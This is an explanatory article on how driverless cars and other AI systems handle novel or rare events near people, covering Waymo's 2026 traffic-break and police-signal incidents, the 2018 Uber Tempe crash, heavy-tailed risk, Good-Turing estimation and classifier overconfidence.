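# Novel and atypical events in direct interaction between people and AI systems

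## When an unfamiliar event becomes a critical situation

AI systems that drive, carry things, answer questions or run errands for people learn most of what they do from records of past situations. Those records are finite, so a system will eventually encounter an event they don't include. Most of these events end harmlessly, but in some the system takes a wrong action near a person, and the outcome depends on whether the system or someone nearby corrects it in time. Much of the public evidence comes from driverless taxis, because they operate on open streets where bystanders film them and regulators collect reports.

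### A traffic break on Interstate 280

On Friday 6 November 2026, California Highway Patrol (CHP) officers were running a traffic break on northbound Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, one or more patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass, which opens an empty stretch of road ahead. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* reports that the purpose was to clear debris. Jalopnik's *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* mentions a construction vehicle ahead and workers standing on the freeway, which may also be true.

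The drivers in the front row stayed behind the patrol cars, but a driverless taxi from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, came up and looked set to go around them. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes a passenger's video in which the taxi edges toward an opening near the patrol cars and hesitates, and an officer then swerves a cruiser into the gap. The taxi dropped back and waited with everyone else. The California Highway Patrol had no contact with Waymo before or afterwards, so the officers improvised the block.

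It is less certain how aggressively the car tried to pass. Jalopnik describes it as speeding past, but Richman, in *San Francisco Waymo Tries to Pass CHP Cars Holding Back Freeway Traffic*, points out that a copy of the footage on Reddit is labeled as sped up. CHP confirmed that several officers used their cars to stop the taxi from passing.

In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, the motoring journalist Mack Hogan recalls his first traffic break, soon after he moved to California. He had never heard of the practice and it confused him, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police because an officer swerving with lights flashing plainly did not want anyone to overtake. General knowledge about police was enough for him, so prior experience of traffic breaks cannot explain why the human drivers responded differently from the car.

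### Novel, atypical, critical

A learned system's *training distribution* is the range of situations it learned from and how often each occurred. A *novel event* is a kind of event that the training data did not contain. An *atypical event* is of a known kind but occurs rarely, or in an unusual form or combination.

It is hard to tell from outside whether the traffic break on Interstate 280 was novel or atypical for the taxi, because a car that had never encountered one could behave the same way as a car that had encountered a handful. Jalopnik calls traffic breaks pretty common in California, and Waymo had been carrying passengers on Bay Area freeways, so its data may well have included some. Those examples may have been too few, or this traffic break may have differed from them in a way the video does not show.

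Developers also set an *operational design domain*: the roads, weather, speeds and tasks in which they mean the system to work. Waymo's included freeways in five of its 13 service areas, according to Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. A traffic break on one of those freeways therefore falls inside the domain, whatever the training data held. An engineer can write the domain down as a list of conditions. Nobody can write down the training distribution that way, and the two boundaries need not coincide. (California's motor-vehicle regulator soon narrowed the domain by barring Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and cited this incident among its reasons, as CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* relates.)

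None of these terms says anything about danger. A *critical situation* is one in which harm will follow unless someone or something responds correctly within the time left. The response succeeds only if

*time to notice + time to decide + time to act ≤ time left before harm*

where "time to act" means how long before the moment of harm the manoeuvre has to begin.

A car travelling at 65 miles per hour (29 metres per second) will reach workers on the road 150 metres ahead in about 5.2 seconds. If it can brake at 6 metres per second squared, it needs 70 metres to stop, so braking has to start at least 2.4 seconds before the car would reach them. That leaves about 2.7 seconds to notice the workers and decide to brake. At 30 miles per hour, the same car needs only 15 metres to stop, which leaves about ten seconds. This is why police slow traffic before anyone walks onto a freeway.

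Unfamiliarity can increase the time a system needs to respond, on the left side of the inequality, and reduce the time available, on the right. If the system does not register an event as unusual, the time it needs has no upper limit. Meanwhile it carries on with an ordinary action, such as moving into a free gap, which may use up the time available. Whether the Interstate 280 episode had become critical depends on how far ahead the debris or the workers were, and none of the press accounts gives that distance. Hogan doubts that the car would have hit anything, but he worries more generally about robotaxis driving on roads that crews believe are closed.

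### Familiar to the machine, expected by people

Whether the machine's training covered an event is one question, and whether the people present expect it is another. Together they give four cases.

Some events are both familiar to the machine and expected by people, such as a queue of cars at a red light. Nearly all driving consists of such events.

Other events are familiar to the machine but catch people unprepared. In January 2026, a Waymo taxi in Santa Monica hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) repeats the company's account that the car detected the child immediately and braked from 17 miles per hour to under six before contact, a lower impact speed than an attentive human driver would have managed. Federal investigators have opened probes, and the comparison with a human driver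 is still a claim by an interested party. That the event was familiar to the car is also an inference, based on its prompt braking and not on any record of what the system learned. If the inference is right, the collision shows that a familiar event can also be critical because it leaves almost no time to react.

Other events are unfamiliar to the machine but ordinary to people. The traffic break is probably one of these (most Californian drivers know the manoeuvre, even if Hogan did not). A plainer example is a crash on 8 May 2026, at an intersection where officers were directing traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) gives the sequence from Waymo's recall filing. An officer signalled a robotaxi to stop, and it stopped. Passing traffic then hid the officer for a moment. The way ahead appeared to be free, so the robotaxi set off and hit another vehicle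 that was coming out from behind a large obstacle. A human driver knows that an order to stop still holds when the officer is briefly out of sight. AutoSpies is a gossipy source, but the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, confirms the outline.

Finally, an event can be unfamiliar to the machine and also unexpected by people. On 30 August 2025, a burning car set fire to the grass beside Interstate 280 in Woodside, south of San Francisco. The flames jumped the highway and closed it in both directions. The Almanac's *Officer steers wayward Waymo to safety after highway fire* (2025) reports that officers escorted stranded southbound drivers the wrong way back along the freeway to an exit. A Waymo among them had driven onto the shoulder, apparently to get around the traffic, and then had to reverse because other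 cars were using the shoulder to escape. An officer eventually called the company, got permission to take the wheel, and drove the car out.

### Why the remedies differ

When an event is unfamiliar only to the machine, people already know the right response. Developers can ask experienced drivers what an officer's raised hand requires, collect examples, and build a test that the software has to pass before release. Waymo did roughly this after the May crash, when it updated its software for manually directed intersections. During the event, anyone who can see the scene and reach the car can supply the right response almost at once.

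A CNN analysis in June 2026, which Scripps News summarises, found hundreds of incidents in which robotaxis allegedly made dangerous manoeuvres or struggled with obstacles that people handle by instinct. Waymo replied that these were largely isolated and that, by its own data, its cars have 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers. Both accounts can be true, because a count of incidents gives no rate without the miles driven, and cars with a low crash rate can still fail in odd ways in situations that a new driver would handle correctly.

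When an event surprises people too, they have no known response to pass on to the AI system. Adding grass fires to the training data helps with the next grass fire, but the next surprise will probably be something else. Asking a person still helps, but that person has to work out what is going on, which uses up the time left. The system can still prepare in ways that do not depend on identifying the event, by keeping its speed low, its margins wide, and an exit open for others. Even caution has drawbacks. Stopping on the shoulder, the obvious precaution for a car, would have blocked an escape route in Woodside.

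The line between the two cases shifts with experience. A Californian expects a traffic break that would surprise a newcomer. Once a wrong-way evacuation has happened, engineers can prepare for another. But Hogan's story suggests that people can also cope with an event they have never seen.

Some experimental evidence supports that last point. *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) is a test built on the video game Angry Birds, in which a player knocks down structures with a slingshot. It applies eight kinds of novelty to five physical situations, such as rolling, falling and sliding, and each changed task is designed so that the old solution no longer works. Human players detected the changes and adapted to them better and faster than the 11 software agents tested. Those agents were small game-playing programs from 2023 or earlier, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current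 systems. Still, some agents that did well before the novelty did much worse after it, which shows that skill at the normal task may not carry over when the task changes.

### Novelty, anomalies and corner cases

The vocabulary of that game experiment comes from SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty), a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. SAIL-ON defines novelty as a situation that violates the implicit or explicit assumptions in an agent's model of the world outside it, including other agents and how they interact. The word "implicit" is important in that definition. Presumably no engineer at Waymo wrote a rule saying that an opening beside a police car is available to whoever gets there first, but a system can still behave as though it held that assumption.

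On this definition, an event is novel only relative to a particular agent. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a simulated fighter jet controlled by an AI agent. The jet has to destroy an ammunition store while avoiding missile launchers of fixed range. When the experimenters increase that range, the missiles shoot the jet down. The agent does not detect the change and sends more aircraft, which are also shot down. A missile that flies 51 kilometres when the agent's model assumes a maximum of 50 also violates an assumption, but most likely does not affect the mission. This is called "nuisance novelty".

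SAIL-ON sorts novelties into eight levels by the part of the world that changes: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events. The traffic break could count as a new action (patrol cars weaving across lanes) or as a new rule (a temporary speed limit on everyone). Chadwick and colleagues accept such overlaps and assign each novelty to the level that fits it best.

Engineers who work on driving perception tend to use the term "corner cases" instead. Jasmin Breitenstein and colleagues sorted these into five levels for a camera-based system in *Systematization of Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (2020). The examples below are illustrative.

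| Level | What is unusual | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Values in part or all of the image | Glare, or dirt on the lens |
| Domain | The general look of the surroundings | Snow, for a system that learned in a dry climate |
| Object | A thing of a kind absent from training | A bear on the road |
| Scene | Known things in an odd place or number | A tree lying across a lane; a street full of demonstrators |
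| Scenario | A pattern that unfolds over time | A pedestrian stepping suddenly into the road |

Novelties lower in the table are harder to detect, whereas a higher level in SAIL-ON's hierarchy does not imply a harder novelty. The traffic break belongs in the bottom row. A single frame shows ordinary police cars, lanes and waiting traffic, and the meaning lies in how the police cars move. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, made much the same observation after the incident, saying that an automated vehicle can identify everything on the road and still often fail to understand the context (WPXI, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways*, 2026).

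The terms "novel", "anomalous" and "corner case" overlap in practice, and Gamage and colleagues note that some researchers call novel situations anomalies or out-of-distribution data, meaning inputs unlike those of the training distribution. An event is novel if it differs from what a particular agent has learned or assumes. An observation is anomalous if it departs from the usual pattern in the data, so a hundred cyclists at once can be anomalous to a system that has seen plenty of cyclists. Whether an event is a corner case also depends on its relevance to the task. The 51-kilometre missile is novel but not much of a corner case, while a child running out from behind a parked car is a corner case even if the system has trained on many such events. Breitenstein and colleagues reserve "anomalous scenario" for something both unseen in training and likely to end in a collision, but in most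 other writing "anomalous" does not imply danger.

### What makes an interaction direct

Interaction is *direct* when a person is within reach of the machine's actions and reacts to them, so that each changes the situation for the other. On Interstate 280, the taxi moved toward a gap, and an officer took that as an attempt to pass and closed the gap. Within a second, the taxi faced a different situation, partly because of its own move. The interaction was not direct when a Waymo drove into a flooded street in San Antonio earlier in 2026. Its software handled the flood badly, but the car was empty and the water did not respond to it.

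Hogan argues that driving is largely social behaviour of this kind. Drivers wave each other through, move to the edge of a lane to show they want to merge, and look at faces to judge who has noticed them. Hesitation is also a signal, whether or not anyone designed it as one. A person's reaction can lengthen the time left, as the officer's swerve did, or shorten it, as when a pedestrian assumes a slowing car is yielding and steps out.

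A chat assistant affects events through what it writes. Someone reads an answer, acts on it, and comes back with a new question shaped by the first answer. But a software agent with access to a person's files or accounts can do damage before that person has read anything.

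## Why training data cannot cover every event

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to the safety comparison on Waymo's website. Just over four months later, one of them still mishandled a traffic break. More data on traffic breaks would presumably have helped. How well more data prepares a system for the next unexpected event depends on how many kinds of unusual event there are and how often each one occurs.

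### Many kinds of event, each very rare

If an engineer ranked by frequency every kind of event that can lead a driverless car into a mistake, double-parked vans and ordinary roadworks would be near the top. A loose horse, or a grass fire that sends traffic the wrong way along a freeway, would be far lower. Most drivers never encounter either, but there are so many kinds of rare event that a large fleet keeps encountering them. Statisticians call a distribution *heavy-tailed* when the probability of extreme values falls off more slowly than exponentially. Writers on automated driving use the term more loosely, for a list whose rare entries add up to a substantial share of the total.

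Developers often improve an automated car by driving it until something goes wrong, fixing the cause, and driving on. In *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018), Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that this cycle may never make the car acceptably safe if dangerous surprises are heavy-tailed, because each fix removes a kind of surprise that was unlikely to recur.

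In a hypothetical example, two fleets each start out encountering one dangerous surprise per million miles. After each fleet has driven as far as Waymo had by June 2026, its engineers permanently fix every kind of surprise it has encountered.

| | Fleet facing 100 kinds | Fleet facing 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| How often each kind occurs | Once per 100 million miles | Once per 100 billion miles |
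| Share of kinds met in 271.3 million miles | 93% | 0.3% |
| Surprises after the fixes | One per 15 million miles | Still about one per million miles |

The argument assumes that each fix prevents only one kind of surprise. That is roughly true of hand-written rules, but a learned system can generalise. A car that has trained on fallen ladders may well steer around a fallen mattress. If one fix covers a thousand kinds of surprise, the fleet on the right becomes like the fleet on the left. The argument also assumes that dangerous surprises, not just odd ones, are heavy-tailed. Koopman offered this as a possibility, and outsiders can't settle it without the companies' logs.

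### Estimating what has not yet appeared

Both fleets in the example meet about 271 surprises, so the total doesn't distinguish them. Repetition does. The fleet facing 100 kinds keeps meeting the same ones, while the fleet facing 100,000 almost never sees one twice. The *Good-Turing estimate*, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, turns this observation into a number:

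*chance that the next event is of an unseen kind ≈ n1 / N*

Here N is the number of events so far and n1 is the number of kinds seen exactly once. If a company has logged 10,000 unusual events, and 300 kinds appear only once, the chance that the next unusual event is of a new kind is 300 / 10,000, or 3%. About 30 of the next 1,000 unusual events will be of a kind not in the log.

The derivation of the formula is short. If kind *i* makes up a share p_i of all events, the chance of meeting it exactly once in N independent events is N × p_i × (1 − p_i)^(N−1). Adding this up over all kinds gives the expected value of n1. Dividing by N leaves the sum of p_i × (1 − p_i)^(N−1), which is the chance that the last event is of a kind that did not appear in the earlier N − 1 events.

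The estimate depends on how finely engineers sort events into kinds. If they file every encounter with police under "emergency vehicle", the log will have few singletons and look more complete than it is. The estimate also gives the total probability of unseen kinds but not their number. If that 3% is spread over ten kinds, another year of driving would reveal most of them, but if it is spread over ten thousand, most would remain unseen.

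The *rule of three* gives an upper bound on the rate of an event that an engineer can name but has never observed. If the event has not occurred in n independent trips, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n. This bound is the rate p at which the chance of no events in n trips is 5%, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3.0/n for small p. After 100,000 test trips without a given failure, its rate could therefore still be as high as about three per 100,000 trips.

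### What half a million trips a week does to rare events

A fleet that makes 500,000 trips a week would have 15 failures a week at a rate of three per 100,000 trips, which sounds tolerable in a test programme. An event that happens on one trip in a million would occur about every two weeks.

The figure of half a million rides a week is Waymo's own and is getting old. The company gave it on X in late March 2026, according to Oh's Sherwood News article *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*. On 3 December, Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026) still gave "more than 500,000". At the end of 2025, Waymo (2025) had said it was on a path to a million rides a week by the end of 2026. The count for California is firmer, and companies have to file it with the state's Public Utilities Commission. In *Waymo’s California Rides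 Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) calculates that it came to about 357,000 rides a week in September. Ride counts also understate exposure, because a car can meet a traffic break with no rider aboard, and 47.9% of Waymo's third-quarter miles in the state were driven empty.

In May 2024 Waymo was giving about 50,000 rides a week, so an event that happens once in a million rides would have come up about every 20 weeks. If the number of rides rises tenfold, the number of strange incidents can too, even if the car is just as good as before. This matters when reading headlines such as The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Scale is only part of the explanation, because Waymo has grown largely by moving into new places, which bring new kinds of event. Hubbard reports that the area covered by Waymo's California filing grew from 1,796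 census tracts to 6,298 in one quarter, though the filing describes permitted territory more than actual trips.

### Combinations, and a world that changes

*Expecting the Unexpected* (Marron, Limonad and colleagues, 2020) lists reasons why the engineers of an autonomous system can never foresee everything, including the number of possible combinations. A car built to handle 100 unusual conditions separately (fog, a dead traffic light, a funeral procession) can encounter them in 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and about 3.9 million groups of four. Most of these combinations never occur, and most that do are harmless.

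Combinations of events are troublesome when the right response differs from what each part would suggest alone. Marron and colleagues describe a two-lane road on which the car's own lane is empty while a long queue fills the other. An empty lane normally means the car can drive on, and a queue in the next lane normally doesn't affect it. Together they probably mean that the empty lane is blocked further along, so the car should join the queue. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, make a similar point about obstacles, which may be hazardous in one place only if there are other obstacles in particular places.

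Real conditions are seldom independent, so multiplying their separate frequencies can make a combination seem rarer than it is. If three independent conditions each affect one trip in a thousand, they should coincide once in a billion trips. But the Woodside fire alone caused the closed freeway, the wrong-way traffic and the police escort, so that combination was far more likely than the multiplication suggests.

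The world also changes after training, which undermines both estimates above because they assume that future events come from the same distribution as past ones. People invent new vehicles and devices after a system goes into service, and owners don't always install updates. Marron and colleagues also mention attackers, who look for what the developers did not prepare for, and developers who knowingly skip unlikely events to save money, expecting a nearby human to help. Sometimes the company itself changes the distribution. Infobae reports that Waymo decided to let 13- to 17-year-olds ride alone in six more cities, and teenagers may well do things in and around a car that adult passengers rarely do.

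Even small changes in conditions can make a trained system perform worse. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a drone controller, trained by trial and error, that beat the Swiss drone-racing champion by half a second. After a slight change to the racetrack, the human champions won easily. The report also describes medical models that lose accuracy on scans from a different make of MRI machine, even though the make has no bearing on the patient's illness.

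### Collecting and generating rare events

The most direct way for developers to cover more rare events is to search the fleet's recordings for rare scenes and give them extra weight in training. In *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (2022), Chiyu Max Jiang and colleagues at Waymo estimated how common objects like each recorded one were in the training data, and sent the rarest to human labellers. Detection of rare objects, such as vehicles of irregular shape, improved by about 31%. This helps perception, but the car also needs a suitable response to the odd vehicles it recognises, and searching the logs can only find events that some car has already recorded.

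Public collections of rare driving scenes serve mainly as tests. *WOD-E2E* (Runsheng Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides 4,021 driving segments from Waymo's recordings, about 12 hours in all, of situations that occur less than 0.03% of the time. Human raters scored possible paths through each scene, so researchers can check whether a model's choice agrees with human judgement as well as compare it with what the recorded car did. This improves measurement but does not yet provide evidence about crashes. The threshold is also generous, since 0.03% is about one in 3,300, which is far more common than one trip in a million, although the units differ.

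Another approach is to invent the events. Hodge and colleagues give a language model the system's requirements and a description of the system and its surroundings, and ask it for test scenarios with obstacles, waypoints and goals. A second language model criticises each scenario so that the first can refine it. A simulator then runs the refined scenario and measures how well the system performs. If the scenario turns out to be an edge case, the program creates variations on it. Otherwise, it tries a different scenario. The whole process runs on a laptop. Hodge and colleagues claim that, in simulation, it finds more edge cases and hazards than baseline generation methods. That would make it a better way of finding faults, but someone still has to fix them, and the fixed system has to do better outside the simulator.

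*World models* go further by generating what the car's sensors would record as it moves through an unfolding scene. In February 2026 Waymo announced one based on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind, and showed it producing camera and lidar data for scenes such as a tornado and an encounter with an elephant. The demonstrations are evidence that such scenes can look right, but they don't measure how much better a car drives after training on them.

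These generators bring in knowledge from outside the fleet. A language model's training text probably covers traffic breaks, and a model trained on general video has some information about elephants. The generators therefore miss different events than the car does, which is a real advantage over searching the logs. But they still have gaps, which tend to follow the assumptions of the people who built them. The scenarios of Hodge and colleagues are lists of spatial coordinates, which can describe a badly placed obstacle but could not easily express that a weaving police car means "stay behind me". Their program also starts from a written description of the operating environment, which they acknowledge may not capture every scenario. The second model's criticism could widen the gaps if it rejects events as unrealistic when they are merely unheard of.

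Events that involve people are even harder to simulate. A simulated tornado only needs to look and move like a real one, but a simulated officer has to react to the car as a real officer would, and somebody has to decide which response by the car counts as correct. If the simulation's makers have never thought about the event, they will get both the officer's reactions and the correct response wrong. Marron and colleagues suggest looking for places where a simulation seems too tidy, such as where all the pedestrians behave alike, and examining those places more closely, which at least directs attention to what the makers left out.

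### Low crash rates and repeated failures

Despite all this, published comparisons strongly suggest that driverless cars crash relatively rarely. The most recent comparison comes from Waymo itself and covers those 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The rates below are per million miles, regardless of fault.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
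|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Waymo has an interest in the result, but it takes its crashes from reports that federal law requires it to file, offers the data for download, and uses methods from peer-reviewed papers. Quartz (2026) notes that the research includes a collaboration with the reinsurer Swiss Re. The difference in serious injuries is also too large to be luck, since the percentages imply about three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58.

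The human benchmark covers all drivers in the same areas, including drunk and distracted ones, so it doesn't show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver. It excludes freeways, where the traffic break happened. For both Waymo and human drivers, a crash counts only if the vehicle itself was in contact with something, so a driver who swerves away from a robotaxi and hits a tree does not add to Waymo's total. Waymo corrects the human injury rate for crashes that nobody reported to the police, but it doesn't correct the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, and leaving those uncorrected favours the humans.

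California's figures give a partial check. Hubbard counts 201 Waymo collisions there in the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters published in that format. The count includes any contact, however minor. Human drivers don't report most of their minor collisions, so the rate can't be fairly compared with a human one.

None of this conflicts with repeated failures in rare events. An overall crash rate is an average over situations, each weighted by how much of the driving it makes up. Suppose that a car crashes a tenth as often as a human in ordinary driving, which is 99.99% of its miles, and a hundred times as often in the remaining 0.01%. If human risk is the same in both, the car's overall rate relative to a human's is

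*0.9999 × 0.1 + 0.0001 × 100 ≈ 0.11*

In this invented example, the car has 89% fewer crashes even though it handles unusual situations very badly. There is a plausible reason for the gain in ordinary driving. Waymo (2026) credits its results to a driver that is never distracted, impaired or tired, and those problems cause crashes on familiar roads every day.

Many failures in rare events also never enter crash statistics, because nobody gets hit. Three driverless Waymos drove into a freeway construction zone on 5 November 2026, the day before the traffic break, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). Similar incidents had happened on 18 May. Waymo said the recent construction-zone encounters on US 101 involved no injuries or collisions, and no reports contradict this, so they don't affect its crash rate. California's motor-vehicle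 department still called the driverless freeway service an imminent hazard, because the cars kept entering zones where people were working.

It is probably not a coincidence that three cars made the mistake, because cars that run the same software share the same gaps. If one car mishandles an event, the next is likely to mishandle it too, whereas a human driver may correctly read a row of cones that the previous driver misread.

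## How a learned system turns an unfamiliar event into a dangerous action

Driverless cars usually process a scene in stages. *Perception* turns the data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of labelled objects. *Prediction* estimates where each object will go, and *planning* picks the car's path and speed. Newer systems merge some of these stages into a single network, but the network still has to solve the same problems. An unfamiliar event can cause an error at any stage. Even if the car perceives the event correctly, it can plan badly, as happened when a Waymo detected a flood and drove into it.

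### A forced choice with false confidence

A *classifier* assigns each input to one of a fixed set of labels. Suppose that a car's classifier has the labels vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian, and a loose horse trots into view. No label fits, but the network still computes a score for each one. A formula called the *softmax* then converts the scores into probabilities:

*p_k = e^(s_k) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + ... + e^(s_K))*

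Here s_k is the score for label k, and K is the number of labels. The probabilities always add up to one, so the classifier cannot indicate that none of the labels fits. If the scores are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Multiplying the scores by five, to 10, 5 and 0, raises the top probability to 0.99 because the softmax depends on the differences between scores. The ranking is the same, and the horse is no more like a vehicle than before. A planner that treats the 0.99 as reliable will predict that the horse will keep to its lane.

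Scores can grow like this because an input is far from anything in the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this for ReLU networks in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. These networks are a very common type, built from units that pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input. Multiplying an input x by a larger and larger number α eventually moves it into a region that extends to infinity, where it stays. From then on, the differences between the scores grow linearly with α. So for almost every x, and any ε above zero, there is an α at which the softmax gives one label a probability of at least 1 − ε.

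The proof requires that no region give two labels scores with the same slope, a condition Hein and colleagues consider very weak. A more serious limitation is that the input has to be able to grow without bound. A camera's pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so the theorem does not apply directly to images, although Hein and colleagues add that the same technique can in principle still produce high-confidence predictions on them. The theorem also doesn't show that a classifier will make a high-confidence prediction about a horse, because an image of a horse is not a scaled-up version of another image.

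The result rules out some easy repairs. Having a planner ignore any label with a probability under 0.9 would not stop the errors in question, because they are above that threshold. Dividing all the scores by a constant would not help either, because a larger α would produce the same confidence. Some other networks, such as *radial basis function* networks, don't have this problem. They score an input by its closeness to the training examples, and far from all of those examples the probability of each of the K labels approaches 1/K.

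Newer image models seem to be better in this respect. *Calibration* is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) compared the calibration of older and current classifiers on artificially corrupted pictures and on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. As the pictures became less like the training data, the older models went from overconfident to extremely overconfident, while the current ones shifted only slightly in that direction. In some of these tests, the current models were better calibrated than on ordinary pictures. This is good evidence about atypical inputs but weaker evidence about novel ones, because both sets of pictures show objects from known categories, so a correct label is always available.

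### A track that restarts with every label

Adding a label for things that fit none of the others does not always prevent a dangerous action. Uber's test cars had such a label, "other", in March 2018, when one of them killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first recorded pedestrian death involving a self-driving car. An employee was in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

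The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) explains how the car's software predicted the movement of objects around it. The software gave most objects a goal based on their label. For example, it normally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It combined the goal with the object's *tracking history*, the list of places where the sensors had already detected it. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the history. Objects labelled "other" got no goal, and the software treated them as stationary.

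| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Continued at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | Continued |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | Continued |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Continued |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternated between vehicle and other | Alternated between stationary and along the next lane | Continued |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Continued |
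| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Continued |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Registered an emergency and withheld braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounded an alert and began a plan to slow gradually |

The sensors worked, and the car detected Herzberg early enough. At a normal walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, a person covers almost eight metres in 5.6 seconds, or about two lanes. Her successive positions would have shown that she was crossing, however the software classified her. But each time the software changed her label, it treated her as a new object and discarded her earlier positions. When a label did last long enough for some history to build up, the software predicted that she would travel along the lane, as vehicles and bicycles normally do. It never labelled her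 a pedestrian, which the NTSB traces to a design that made no provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The road itself was familiar, since Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

Uber had limited the software's braking to 7 metres per second squared, and the braking could build up by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 45 miles per hour (20 metres per second). It would cover that distance in 2.1 seconds at its original speed, so braking had to start at least that long before impact. Detection came 5.6 seconds before impact, which left 3.5 seconds to identify the emergency. The software registered it 1.2 seconds before impact, 0.9 seconds too late for the car to stop in time.

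It then did nothing for another second. Uber had programmed this pause, called *action suppression*, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During the pause, the software was supposed to check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator was supposed to take over, but the car did not alert her that the pause had started. Even after the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. If the car had braked at full force 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have hit Herzberg at less than 20 miles per hour. It was going 39 when the operator grabbed the wheel, 0.02 seconds before impact.

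The operator had looked down toward where she had put her phone about six seconds before the crash, and looked up again about one second before it. Fortune (2019) reports that she was watching a video. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and it named her distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators. Both conclusions seem fair, because Uber's design relied on the operator in the emergencies where the software limited its response.

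The Volvo SUV that Uber had modified came with its own emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off, partly because the two sets of radar might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path. The factory system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors. Still, the factory system, which was much simpler, might well have done better because it did not need to predict her path several seconds ahead.

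Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when the label changes. Fortune reports Uber's claim that the new version would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before impact. That would have been early enough by the calculation above, although Uber's engineers already knew the details of the crash they were replaying. The crash also shows that the danger of an uncertain classification depends on how the rest of the software responds to it. Repeated relabelling was a sign that the object was unfamiliar, and Uber's software could have slowed the car in response.

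### An order that lapses out of sight

In Tempe the software discarded a record of where something had been, and a Waymo that crashed on 8 May 2026 seems to have lost track of an instruction. The car had stopped for an officer, but once passing traffic hid the officer, it moved off and hit another vehicle. The crash led to Waymo's recall 26E087. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), this recall and the one issued the same day for closed freeway lanes both appear to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 cars.

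TecnoAndroid, an Italian technology site, attributes the car's behavior to the system keeping no memory of the officer's gesture. This may be right, but it is the site's own interpretation. The software may instead have stored the gesture and let it expire after a few seconds, or treated the officer's disappearance as a sign that normal traffic rules applied again. In each case, the car would have moved off at the same moment.

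A system that chooses its action only from what its sensors detect at that moment must do the same thing whenever two views match. If an officer at an intersection orders the system to stop and is then hidden from view, the intersection can look exactly as it would with no officer there, but the system should wait in the first case and go in the second. No amount of training on single moments will teach it to tell the two apart. It has to choose from the whole sequence of what its sensors have detected, or from a summary of that sequence that includes the order to stop.

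A system that remembers an officer's order also needs to know how long the order lasts. If it drops the order after two seconds, a passing lorry can block its view of the officer long enough to cancel the order. The car may stay at the line after the officer has left if the system never drops the order. People use clues such as whether the cross-traffic is still obeying someone. Developers can collect examples of these clues once they know about the problem, but before the crash the examples probably looked like ordinary intersections with a briefly blocked view.

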